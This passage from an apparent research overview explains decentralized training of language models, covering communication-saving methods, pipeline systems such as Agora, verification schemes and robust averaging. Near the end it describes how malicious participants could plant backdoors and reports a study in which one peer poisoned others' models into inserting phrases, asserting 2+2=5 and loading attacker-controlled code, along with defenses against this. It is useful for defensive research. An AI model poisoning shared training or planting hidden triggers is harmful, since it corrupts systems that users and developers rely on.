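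In Epoch AI's example, compression by a factor of 146 would cut each upload from about four days to 41 minutes. With an upload every 500 inner steps, the whole run would need about 13 days of uploading. This assumes that such heavy compression still works with so many inner steps, but Sarfi and colleagues found that nodes have to send more values when they synchronize less often. With an upload every 30 inner steps, as in Covenant-72B, the run would need more than seven months of uploading.

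### Training while the data travels

DiLoCo's nodes sit idle during each exchange and leave their connections unused between exchanges. Streaming DiLoCo, introduced by Douillard and colleagues in 2025, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizing them in turn. With 100 inner steps and two fragments, nodes might send one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total amount of data sent stays the same, but if a 24-layer model is divided into fragments of three layers, nodes never have to send more than an eighth of it at once.

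The nodes also keep training while a fragment is on its way. By the time the shared update arrives, a node has changed its own version of the fragment, so it mixes the two, for example in equal parts. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five, because longer delays saved little more time in their simulations.

The full Streaming DiLoCo method, with 4-bit messages and 100 inner steps, reached the same loss as ordinary training, 2.45, on a model of a billion parameters and 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo 11. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, ordinary training would take an estimated 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75, compared with 6.75 if communication took no time. The main experiments used only two copies of the model, which is the easiest case.

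In the simulations, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Even one gigabit per second is about 17 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example, so Streaming DiLoCo would suit data centers in different cities better than home users. The required bandwidth hardly rises with model size because, as models get wider, the computation for each step grows faster than the amount of data sent. Slower chips also need less bandwidth because they take longer to complete the same number of steps.

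Later work casts some doubt on how useful the overlap is on slow connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use overlap without fragments on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, after checking the details with Streaming DiLoCo's developers. Training broke down after about 900 steps with a delay of five steps, and after about 500 with Streaming DiLoCo's own settings. The fragments therefore seem essential for stability, perhaps because with them only a small part of the model is out of date at any time. Five steps were also too short to hide much of the transfer at the low bandwidths considered in the paper.

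Compression could change that. Covenant-72B's nodes computed for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps of 40 seconds each, and then communicated for 70 seconds, so two steps of overlap would in principle cover the whole exchange. Overlap would gain little, however, because the nodes were already computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues put the figure at 82% for INTELLECT-1, which sent every value at 8 bits. Sarfi and colleagues have combined SparseLoCo with fragments on a one-billion-parameter model, which cut peak traffic to a third with no change in the loss.

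### Slow and missing nodes

All these methods still make every node wait for the slowest. This is a serious problem on the internet, where people switch machines off and own different hardware, but it also affects the largest data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem for Google's own chips. The system has multiple "learners", each a group of chips with a full copy of the model, and a central "syncer" that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version.

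Learners train continuously, without waiting, and report how many steps they have taken and how many tokens they have processed. When a fragment is due, the syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare before the update is due, the syncer waits a little longer for others, a delay called the grace window. It then combines the fragments it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends out the result. A learner that drops out has no weight in the average. When it returns, it gets the current version and resumes training.

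The team tested this with simulated failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, compared with 88% for training with eight learners. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for one trained in the ordinary way with no failures.

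The grace window turned out to matter when the chips differed in speed. In a test with two kinds of chip and some added variation, the researchers compared three rules for the syncer:

| Rule | Time doing useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

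The grace window kept the slow chips from delaying training or reducing the model's quality. Without it, the syncer usually received an update from only one learner at a time, and the model was worse.

Extra learners could also join for part of a run, which is the kind of flexibility a network of volunteers needs. Going from 4 to 16 learners for half of the computation shortened training by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary data parallelism. Adding just one learner shortened training by 10%, whereas with ordinary data parallelism it made training 7% slower because of the overhead.

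But Google built the system for a single owner. It used at most thousands of real chips, and the failures were simulated. The syncer is a central server, so trust is concentrated there as it is in federated learning, and the system assumes every learner is honest.

### What many copies cost

Nodes that synchronize only occasionally learn slightly less efficiently than nodes that synchronize at every step. Charles and colleagues measured the difference in models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four and eight copies of each model and 30 inner steps between synchronizations. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, however many copies shared the work. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The percentages below show how DiLoCo's loss differed from that of ordinary training.

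| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo with a single copy of the model saves no communication, but it beats ordinary training because the occasional outer step with momentum itself helps. Adding copies makes the loss worse, though this penalty clearly shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale, but with four copies the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. They used predicted settings for the two largest models, so better tuning might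 have helped.

They summarized the results up to 2.4 billion parameters in a formula for the loss L, given N parameters and M copies:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the number of copies raises the loss by about 0.8%. Even this small increase matters, because reducing loss takes a lot of compute. Compute grows with the square of the model size N here, because a larger model is also trained on more text, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Making up for a loss that is 1% too high therefore takes over a fifth more compute.

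Epoch AI infers from these results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase raises the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 copies would need about 6 times as much, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. The formula itself gives a factor of 1.6 for eight copies and nearly 9 for 10,000. Charles and colleagues also found that a different formula, in which the number of copies changes how fast the loss falls with model size, made better predictions for models they had held back, so there is little reason to trust the simpler formula at a thousand times the number of copies in the data.

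In the first DiLoCo experiments, perplexity improved as Douillard and colleagues went from 1 node to 16 and stayed about the same at 64. Each added node brought its own data and compute, so the results showed that extra nodes help but not how much of their work was wasted.

Sarfi and colleagues have since tested up to 32 copies with a fixed amount of data. These are the final losses for a model with 512 million parameters and 50 inner steps, with the best compression setting for SparseLoCo in each case:

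| Method | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

If loss depends on compute as in the formula above, SparseLoCo with 32 copies would need about four times the compute of ordinary training to reach the same loss, and DiLoCo nearly six times. Epoch AI's rule would predict a factor of only two. The conversion is rough because the two groups used different text and models. Much of the gap comes from synchronizing less often. With 15 inner steps, SparseLoCo's loss at 32 copies was 2.77, which corresponds to a factor of just under two. Synchronizing less often reduces communication but requires more compute, so a network on slow connections may need more compute than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

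Larger models also do better here. With 2 billion parameters, 16 copies and 50 inner steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36 and ordinary training 2.34, a gap equivalent to about a fifth more compute. At 512 million parameters, the gap was equivalent to more than twice the compute. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners roughly matched ordinary training on benchmarks at up to 9 billion parameters.

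The controlled tests cover either large models with a few copies or small models with a few dozen. Covenant-72B combined a large model with an average of about 17 contributing nodes per round. Its benchmark scores were broadly similar to those of older models of its size trained in data centers, but the data and training recipes differed, and Sarfi and colleagues say an exact comparison at this scale would be impractical. Estimates of the penalty for training with thousands of copies are still extrapolations.

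Few networks could hold thousands of copies of a large model, because each node needs enough memory for a whole copy. Douillard and colleagues (2025) count 12 bytes per parameter for the parameters and the data that the AdamW optimizer stores, which comes to 864 gigabytes for a model with 72 billion parameters. The Covenant-72B training run required at least eight Nvidia B200 chips from each participant. People with a single graphics card can join a run of that size only if the network also splits the model across machines.

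## Can a model be trained when each participant does only part of the work?

At 12 bytes per parameter, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory has room to train about 2 billion parameters. A network could therefore split a 72-billion-parameter model across 36 such cards.

Pipeline parallelism is the most developed way to divide a model over the internet. The network cuts the model into stages, each a few consecutive layers, and gives each node one stage. Text enters the first stage, which passes its results, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. The gradients then travel back through the stages. The pipeline processes many pieces of text at the same time to keep all the stages busy.

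### Why larger models can cope with slow connections

The data that travels between stages is one vector per token, with as many numbers as the model is wide. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, at 16 bits each, this comes to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits per token

A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second can send about 900 such vectors a second. A node in the middle of the pipeline must also send back a gradient of the same size for each token, so it can handle about 450 tokens a second.

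A graphics card that does 50 trillion useful operations a second could process about 10,000 tokens a second, 23 times as many as the connection can carry. A layer has roughly 12 × width² parameters, so four layers of this width have about 800 million, and training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the nodes could compress the vectors a hundredfold, the connection would carry about 90,000 tokens a second in one direction, or 45,000 with the gradients, and the card would become the bottleneck.

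Making the model wider also helps. Doubling the width doubles the length of each vector but quadruples the computation per token. The card now processes about 2,600 tokens a second and the connection carries about 230, so the card is only 11 times faster than the connection. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) named this the square-cube law. In their simplified version, a stage multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends on a result with n² numbers. The researchers checked the law by measuring how busy graphics chips stayed on connections of 500 megabits per second. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds is typical between machines on different continents.

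| Model | Chip busy, no added delay | Chip busy, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, a small language model | 18% | 3% |
| Width 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| Width 12,288, as in GPT-3 | 82% | 60% |
| Width 4,096, three layers per machine, 8-bit messages | 90% | 72% |

However, the square-cube law favors larger models only when participants have spare memory. Four layers at twice the width have four times as many parameters and would need about 39 gigabytes instead of 10. If a participant has room for only the original 800 million parameters, it can hold just one of the wider layers. It then does the same amount of computation per token as before but has twice the traffic, so its connection is a worse bottleneck than with the smaller model.

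### Routing around slow and missing nodes

An ordinary pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest member and stops if any member leaves. In SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues' system, several nodes hold copies of each stage, and any of them can take the next piece of work. A node that is twice as fast gets twice as much work. If a node disappears, another node in the same stage takes over its work, and training can continue as long as every stage has at least one node.

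Every five minutes, a node also switches from the least busy stage to the busiest and downloads that stage's parameters. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using a 32-hour record of cloud machines joining and leaving. With switching, the pipeline averaged 96% of the best possible speed overall and 89% in the last hour, compared with 83% and 45% without it.

They also trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 low-end cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time. It learned about as well as a comparison model trained on 128 much faster chips. The model had only 1 billion parameters, but it used each layer's parameters 16 times, so it took as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion. Reusing layers also reduced the amount of gradient data that nodes had to exchange, which made the test easier than training an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model.

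### How Agora works

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that the startup Pluralis Research developed from SWARM and used to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Its workers have graphics cards, and each holds one stage. Its trainers hold no parameters and need no graphics card; they carry data between the workers. Training goes as follows:

1. A trainer sends a sequence of text to a worker in the first stage, gets the activations back, keeps a copy and forwards them to a worker in the next stage.
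2. A worker in the last stage computes the loss. The trainer then visits the same workers in reverse order and gives each one its original input and the gradient from the stage after it.
3. Each worker repeats its part of the forward computation, calculates the gradients for its own parameters and adds them to a running total on its machine.
4. Once the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 sequences between them, each takes an optimizer step using only the gradients it has accumulated itself.
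5. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5% of their parameters, choosing a different 5% each time. After 400 steps they have averaged all of them.

Little is lost when a worker leaves, because the trainers store the activations. Workers announce themselves every 30 seconds in a distributed hash table, a directory that the nodes store jointly. Trainers find workers through this directory, and they favor the fast ones and temporarily ban any that don't respond. But data returns to the trainer after every stage, so each additional stage adds a round trip. Each trainer also handles only one sequence at a time, and it takes hundreds of trainers to keep the workers busy.

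A new worker downloads its stage from cloud storage, but the other workers keep training in the meantime, so its copy is out of date by the time the download finishes. For its first 400 steps, it therefore only receives the averaged parameters. For the next 100, it processes text to bring its optimizer up to date, but its own parameters still don't count toward the average.

### Compressing the signals and averaging in the background

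The model represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of activations at 32 bits per number. Sending these activations at 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds at every stage boundary. Agora makes the activations a hundred times smaller by changing the model itself.

In a language model of this type, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. Agora lets layers add only combinations of about 51 fixed directions, out of a possible 5,120. As a small example, if every layer can add only multiples of (1, 2, 2), the total is also a multiple of (1, 2, 2), and a single number describes it exactly. Similarly, an Agora node sends about 51 numbers and the receiver rebuilds all 5,120. The vector also has a fixed part that both sides already know, so the sender leaves it out.

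This loses nothing in transit, but it restricts what the model can learn. An unrestricted version would have about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion. Training went nearly as well as in a centralized run, but that run used the same restricted design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction hurts performance.

Workers continue to train while averaging runs in the background. Suppose a parameter is at 1.00 when a round starts, and the average is 1.10. By the time the average arrives, the worker may have moved its own copy to 0.97. Replacing that copy with 1.10 would discard what the worker learned in the meantime, so Agora instead adds the difference between the average and the starting value, 0.10, to get 1.07.

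The copies of a stage differ slightly between rounds, so the trainer has to return to the same workers for the gradients. When Avraham and colleagues let it use other workers for the backward pass, the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

Contributors to the 8.6-billion-parameter run needed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. A single consumer graphics card was enough, whereas Covenant-72B required eight data-center chips. But by Avraham and colleagues' worst-case estimate, a contributor has to send and receive at least 113 megabits per second, almost twice the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI gives.

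The run also depended heavily on Pluralis. Contributors could hold only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, kept four workers in each middle stage, calculated all the averages, stored the checkpoints and decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", although they want the protocol to eventually work without a central operator.

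### How much unevenness Agora tolerates

Avraham and colleagues tested the system's limits on models with 1 billion parameters, four stages and up to 16 workers per stage. In one test they slowed some workers' connections until the fastest workers processed two, then four, and finally ten times as many sequences as the slowest. About 87 workers joined and 87 left during the test. The loss mostly stayed close to that of a run with equally fast workers and no departures.

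They then added 36 workers with a delay of 80 milliseconds. Some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes, and learning slowed. Seven of the new workers repeatedly failed to complete the averaging and shut themselves down, as the software requires, after which learning recovered. All the machines in these tests had the same graphics card, so the results show that Agora tolerates unequal amounts of work, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles a mixture of cards with different speeds and memory.

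A second test gave all workers the same amount of work and made some fail during averaging, by hanging or disconnecting. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round, and sped up again once the faulty ones were gone. Agora workers now quit after failing two rounds out of three. The 85% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single run in which the kind and number of failures kept changing. The run still suggests that a network can lose many workers over time without much harm, as long as most of those present at any moment are reliable.

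### Can a network keep its model from its own participants?

Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights. This was true of a contributor holding one stage, but Pluralis had workers in every stage and stored the checkpoints, so it could have assembled the whole model. A contributor could also try to collect the stages one by one by leaving and rejoining under new names.

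Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, propose a defense against this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025). Their motive is economic. If participants can copy the finished model, the network cannot charge for its use and pay back those who trained it.

Their method keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose the first stage passes a single number to the second. The network can double the first stage's output and have the second stage halve its input, which leaves the result the same. Later it can multiply the output by a further 5 and divide the input by a further 5. Someone who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second would have one stage that multiplies by 2 and another that divides by 10, so together they would give a fifth of the correct result. In a real model, the multiplier is a random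 matrix with millions of entries. Neighboring stages apply it and its inverse to their weights and then delete both.

Stages still fit if the attacker collects them within three consecutive changes, because a participant sees the matrix for the change it takes part in. Long and colleagues calculate the chance of getting all of them in time. If the attacker has a share p of the nodes, and the network has S stages with R copies of each, the chance over T changes is about

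(T − 2) × [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S

as long as the result is small. With ten stages, ten copies of each and a change every 30 seconds, an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes has about a one in two billion chance of succeeding within a year. With 1% of the nodes, it could expect to succeed in about eight months, and with 2%, in about a day. The formula assumes that nodes get new places at random after each change. Long and colleagues would make the attack harder by keeping nodes in the same stage and making newcomers wait. Still, the protection depends on no attacker or group of attackers having more than a very small share of the network.

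They tested three things, all in simulations on a single machine:

- Two finished models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, gave practically the same output after 10,000 changes, provided the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights.
- GPT-2 models of three sizes learned as well with the changes as without them, and training took only 1.6% longer.
- An attacker with a full set of mismatched layers from a 1-billion-parameter model would have to retrain it, using at least 60% of the text needed to train from scratch to the same quality.

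The 60% figure comes from the best retraining attack they tried, so a better attack could need less retraining. They also mismatched every layer with its neighbors, whereas an attacker who collected Agora's seven stages would have blocks of four to six layers that still fit together. Recovering the model from those blocks might take much less retraining.

An attacker might also work out the matrices. If the same text passes through the model at two times, comparing the activations reveals the combined matrix for all the changes in between. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same text is very unlikely to come up twice, and because the network could detect a node that sends fake activations. That is a reasonable assumption during training. But once the model is open to the public, an attacker can pose as a customer and submit the same prompts repeatedly until some pass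 through its own nodes.

The method also relies on participants to delete the matrices. An attacker who continuously held every second stage and kept the matrices would have those for every boundary. The attacker could then collect the remaining stages at any time and convert them to match.

Long and colleagues say they assume most participants are honest, and that they did not test a real network or attacks that exploit timing. The protection has not been used in a large run. It requires an optimizer such as Muon. It does not work with AdamW, which the Agora run used, because AdamW stores squared gradients, which lose their signs and cannot be converted when the weights change. If the method worked at scale, nobody could inspect the model's weights or switch the model off, which Long and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

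### Splitting a model by experts

Another way to divide the work is to train a mixture-of-experts model with different experts on different nodes, since each token uses only a few experts. Epoch AI names two projects that do this, Learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025). But a token's data has to travel to the right experts and back in every layer that has them, whereas a pipeline sends it over the network only once per stage. Avraham and colleagues note that even inside a data center, the developers of DeepSeek-V3 limited how many nodes each token could visit. According to Long and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated the Learning@home approach with more than 257 million parameters.

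### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide. Developers use it after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 out of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Correct attempts score 0.75 above average and wrong ones 0.25 below, and the update makes each more or less likely accordingly.

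Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation but very little communication between nodes. Each node needs a copy of the model, but it can work on its own problems without waiting for the others, and it sends back text instead of gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes. A small central cluster can then use the attempts to update the model.

The nodes also don't need the latest version of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned equally well when the attempts came from versions up to four steps old. Nodes can therefore keep generating with an old version while the new one is on its way, so a slow connection doesn't have to hold up training.

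Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, also ran INTELLECT-2. It started with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further for about two weeks on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Contributors generated the attempts on their own machines, other trusted machines checked them, and Prime Intellect's cluster then updated the model.

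Sending the new version, 62 gigabytes of weights, to all nodes took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, enough checked attempts were available about 22 minutes later. The cluster needed about 22 minutes to train on each batch of attempts, so it spent little time waiting. The model got better at solving the problems. Another goal was to teach it to keep its reasoning to a requested length, but the runs were too short for that.

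The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, or 82% of the total. This is surprisingly large, since generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on one. One reason is that the nodes had to produce many more attempts than the cluster used, because the project discarded problems on which all 16 attempts got the same score. Identical scores don't show which attempts were better.

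This kind of training still leaves out the smallest machines, because a node has to hold the whole model to generate text. INTELLECT-2 takes up 62 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte card. Pipelines can help here too. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used them in SYNTHETIC-2, a decentralized project to generate training data.

INTELLECT-2 also depended on a central operator, Prime Intellect, which ran the cluster that updated the model, the servers that distributed it and the software that assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues described this central coordination as a potential single point of failure and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system, but updating the model would still require a cluster able to train the full model.

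In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far, with more than 800 nodes. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, was a larger project. It also let nodes generate attempts with slightly outdated versions of the model, but the company trained it centrally. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3's success to make larger decentralized runs easier. INTELLECT-3 is good evidence that the training method works at a larger scale, but it is not evidence that a network of independent contributors could supply the computing power.

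## How does an open network deal with participants who cheat or sabotage?

An open training network has to use work from machines that its organizers cannot inspect. Some of those machines will simply fail, as they do in data centers. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Training methods that tolerate slow and missing machines can handle most of these failures.

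A network that pays its contributors also attracts free riders. A participant might copy someone else's update instead of computing one, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. Free riders waste money and slow training, but they aren't trying to harm the model.

A saboteur may aim to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, such as a particular word. Sabotage can be harder to notice than failure or free riding, because a saboteur may do all the required work and do it well.

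### Why a plain average is fragile

Most networks combine updates by averaging them, and a single participant can shift a plain average to any value by choosing what it sends. Suppose 20 peers train a model with a single parameter, and the 19 honest ones all send an update of 1. If the last peer sends −1,000, the average is (19 − 1,000) / 20, or about −49.

A network can clip updates, which shortens any above a maximum length, or normalize them, which scales them all to the same length. It can also replace the average update with the median, the middle value, taken separately for each parameter.

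| How the network combines the updates | Last peer sends 1 | Last peer sends −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | −49.05 |
| Average after clipping at 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average after normalizing to 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the peers are dishonest. Clipping or normalizing limits each dishonest peer's effect but doesn't eliminate it. If five out of 20 peers sent −1,000, the normalized average would fall to 0.5.

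Limiting the size of an update does not limit its direction, so a patient saboteur can still push the model a little in every round. The guarantee for the median depends on the share of accounts that are honest, and in an open network one person may hold many accounts. Finally, secure aggregation protects participants' data by hiding their individual updates, but computing a median requires those updates, so this protection makes saboteurs harder to catch.

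### When honest nodes hold different data

These methods, known as robust averaging, work best when honest updates are similar. Suppose the data from 12 hospitals would put a parameter at 0, and the data from 8 others would put it at 10. The average is 4 but the median is 0, so a model that uses the median learns nothing from the 8 hospitals. A filter that removes unusual updates has the same drawback, because an update from a hospital with unusual patients can look like an attack.

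Saboteurs can also distort the result more when honest peers have different data. If 11 honest peers all send 1, nine dishonest peers cannot move the median. If the honest values instead run from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, nine very low values from dishonest peers lower the median from 5 to 0.5.

Networks that train language models can largely avoid the problem by giving each peer a random portion of the same public text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, rely on this when they normalize updates, since honest updates from similar data should have similar lengths. They also note that many of the more sophisticated methods slow down learning or add a lot of overhead. A network of hospitals would have a harder choice, since hospitals train together because their data differ.

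### Gauntlet: testing what an update does

Robust averaging does not test whether an update improves the model. Gauntlet, the scoring system that Lidin and colleagues designed, does. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays participants in tokens. Participants called validators put some of their own tokens at risk and score the others:

1. A validator measures the model's loss on random text, applies a scaled-down version of one peer's update and measures the loss again. The peer's score is the drop in loss.
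2. It repeats the test on text that the network assigned to that peer for the round. An honest update should help more on this text, because the peer trained on it.
3. It ranks the peers tested in that round and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as in competitive games. The scores themselves vary too much between rounds to compare directly.
4. It runs quick checks on a larger group of peers, to confirm that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and that each peer's copy of the model is within about three steps of its own.

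The assigned text helps expose copying. Each test counts as +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text than on random text and −1 if it helped less, and the validator keeps a running average. A peer that passes 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A copied update should do no better on the copier's assigned text than on any other text, so the copier averages about zero. The final score is this average multiplied by the long-term rating, so the copier's final score is also close to zero.

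Rewards grow with the square of the score, measured from the lowest score in the network. If ten graphics cards together earned ten times the score of one, running them as a single peer would pay ten times as much as registering each separately. This discourages people from opening extra accounts, but it also favors people with a lot of hardware.

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model in a run that anyone could join. The model came within half a point of a conventionally trained model on three benchmarks. The network kept only the sign of each averaged value, so every parameter moved by the same small amount. This alone would not have stopped the peer that sent −1,000, because an average of −49 still has the wrong sign. The network therefore normalized the updates before averaging them.

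Covenant-72B used the same scoring system for a model 60 times as large. Lidin and colleagues scaled each peer's update relative to the median update length, again to keep any single peer from dominating the average.

Scoring takes much less computation than training because the validator only measures losses on small samples. Even so, validators in the first run could test only five peers per round, while the average included updates from the 15 peers with the best scores. At least ten updates therefore entered the model each round based on their senders' past records.

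Gauntlet also rewards peers for their results, regardless of how they achieve them. Participants could process more text than the standard software did, so the developers could only estimate the total, at 100 to 200 billion tokens. The run's training compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of two.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious peers may go undetected. They simulated a peer that trained on extra data and one that had fallen behind, but not one that inserted a backdoor. A backdoor is especially likely to go undetected because the loss on random text barely depends on how a model responds to a trigger that almost never appears in that text.

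The loss test is also harder to apply to a pipeline, where each node changes only part of the model and the effect of that change depends on the other parts. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating each node's effect on the loss by sampling different paths through the pipeline.

### TOPLOC: checking where text came from

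In decentralized reinforcement learning, contributors send in generated text, and they could save money by using a cheaper model than the one the project specifies. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this, developed mostly at Prime Intellect.

As a model generates text, its last layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the node records the 128 largest numbers and their positions, compressed to 258 bytes. Storing all the numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens. The compressed record of a 10,000-token attempt takes about 80 kilobytes.

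A validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. The validator needs enough memory for the model, but the check is much faster than generation because it can process all the tokens at once.

The numbers rarely match exactly because different chips round differently. Rounding affects large numbers least, so Ong and colleagues chose those. They allow up to 38 of the 128 numbers to differ in order of magnitude (measured in powers of two), and set separate limits on smaller deviations. The method made no errors in their tests. Honest nodes had at most 28 such differences, even with different graphics cards and software, while adding a short hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67 and using a different model produced at least 125.

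However, it cannot detect a node that generates the text with a model that needs less compute and uses the correct model only to produce the record. Small changes to the prompt or the model's weights are also harder to catch. Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one such method would take about 23 days to produce a proof for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

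### Verde: repeating the work

A more direct way to check a computation is to have someone else repeat it. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), mostly at the startup Gensyn, developed a version called *Verde*. A client gives the same training job to two or more trainers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole job.

The trainers save checkpoints of the model and send the referee a short digital fingerprint of each. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the fingerprints differ. The trainers then repeat the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often, until the dispute is narrowed to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee computes only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a trainer repeats less than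 6% of its work.

This requires honest trainers to get exactly the same result, which they normally don't. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics cards add numbers in different orders, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same.

Fixing the order slows the chips down. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on a data-center card with 40 gigabytes of memory and 374% longer on a smaller one. With two trainers, the total computing time is 3.3 to 9.5 times that of ordinary training, still far below the factor of at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs. The software also supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one graphics card per trainer, which would not be enough for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

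The client gets the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them report the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. "Correct" here means that the trainers followed the client's instructions, so if the training data contain poisoned examples, honest trainers will all produce the same poisoned model.

### What happened when researchers poisoned training

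*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested sabotage in decentralized reinforcement learning. Four participants trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics or programming problems and shared their answers with one another. One malicious participant tried to pass on unwanted behavior to the other three.

| Unwanted behavior | Result in the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
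| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | in almost 100% of answers |
| Stating that 2 and 2 make 5 | success rate of about 90% |
| Loading outside code that an attacker could control | success rate of over 50% |
| Writing needlessly long answers | length more than doubled |

The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so an attempt could earn the full reward and still contain something harmful. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses. One rejects text that the receiving node's own model would be very unlikely to produce, a check that works mainly when all nodes have the same model. The other uses a separate language model to judge the answers. The defenses stopped every attack except the long answers, which are hard to distinguish from thorough ones. A cap on length would limit the damage.

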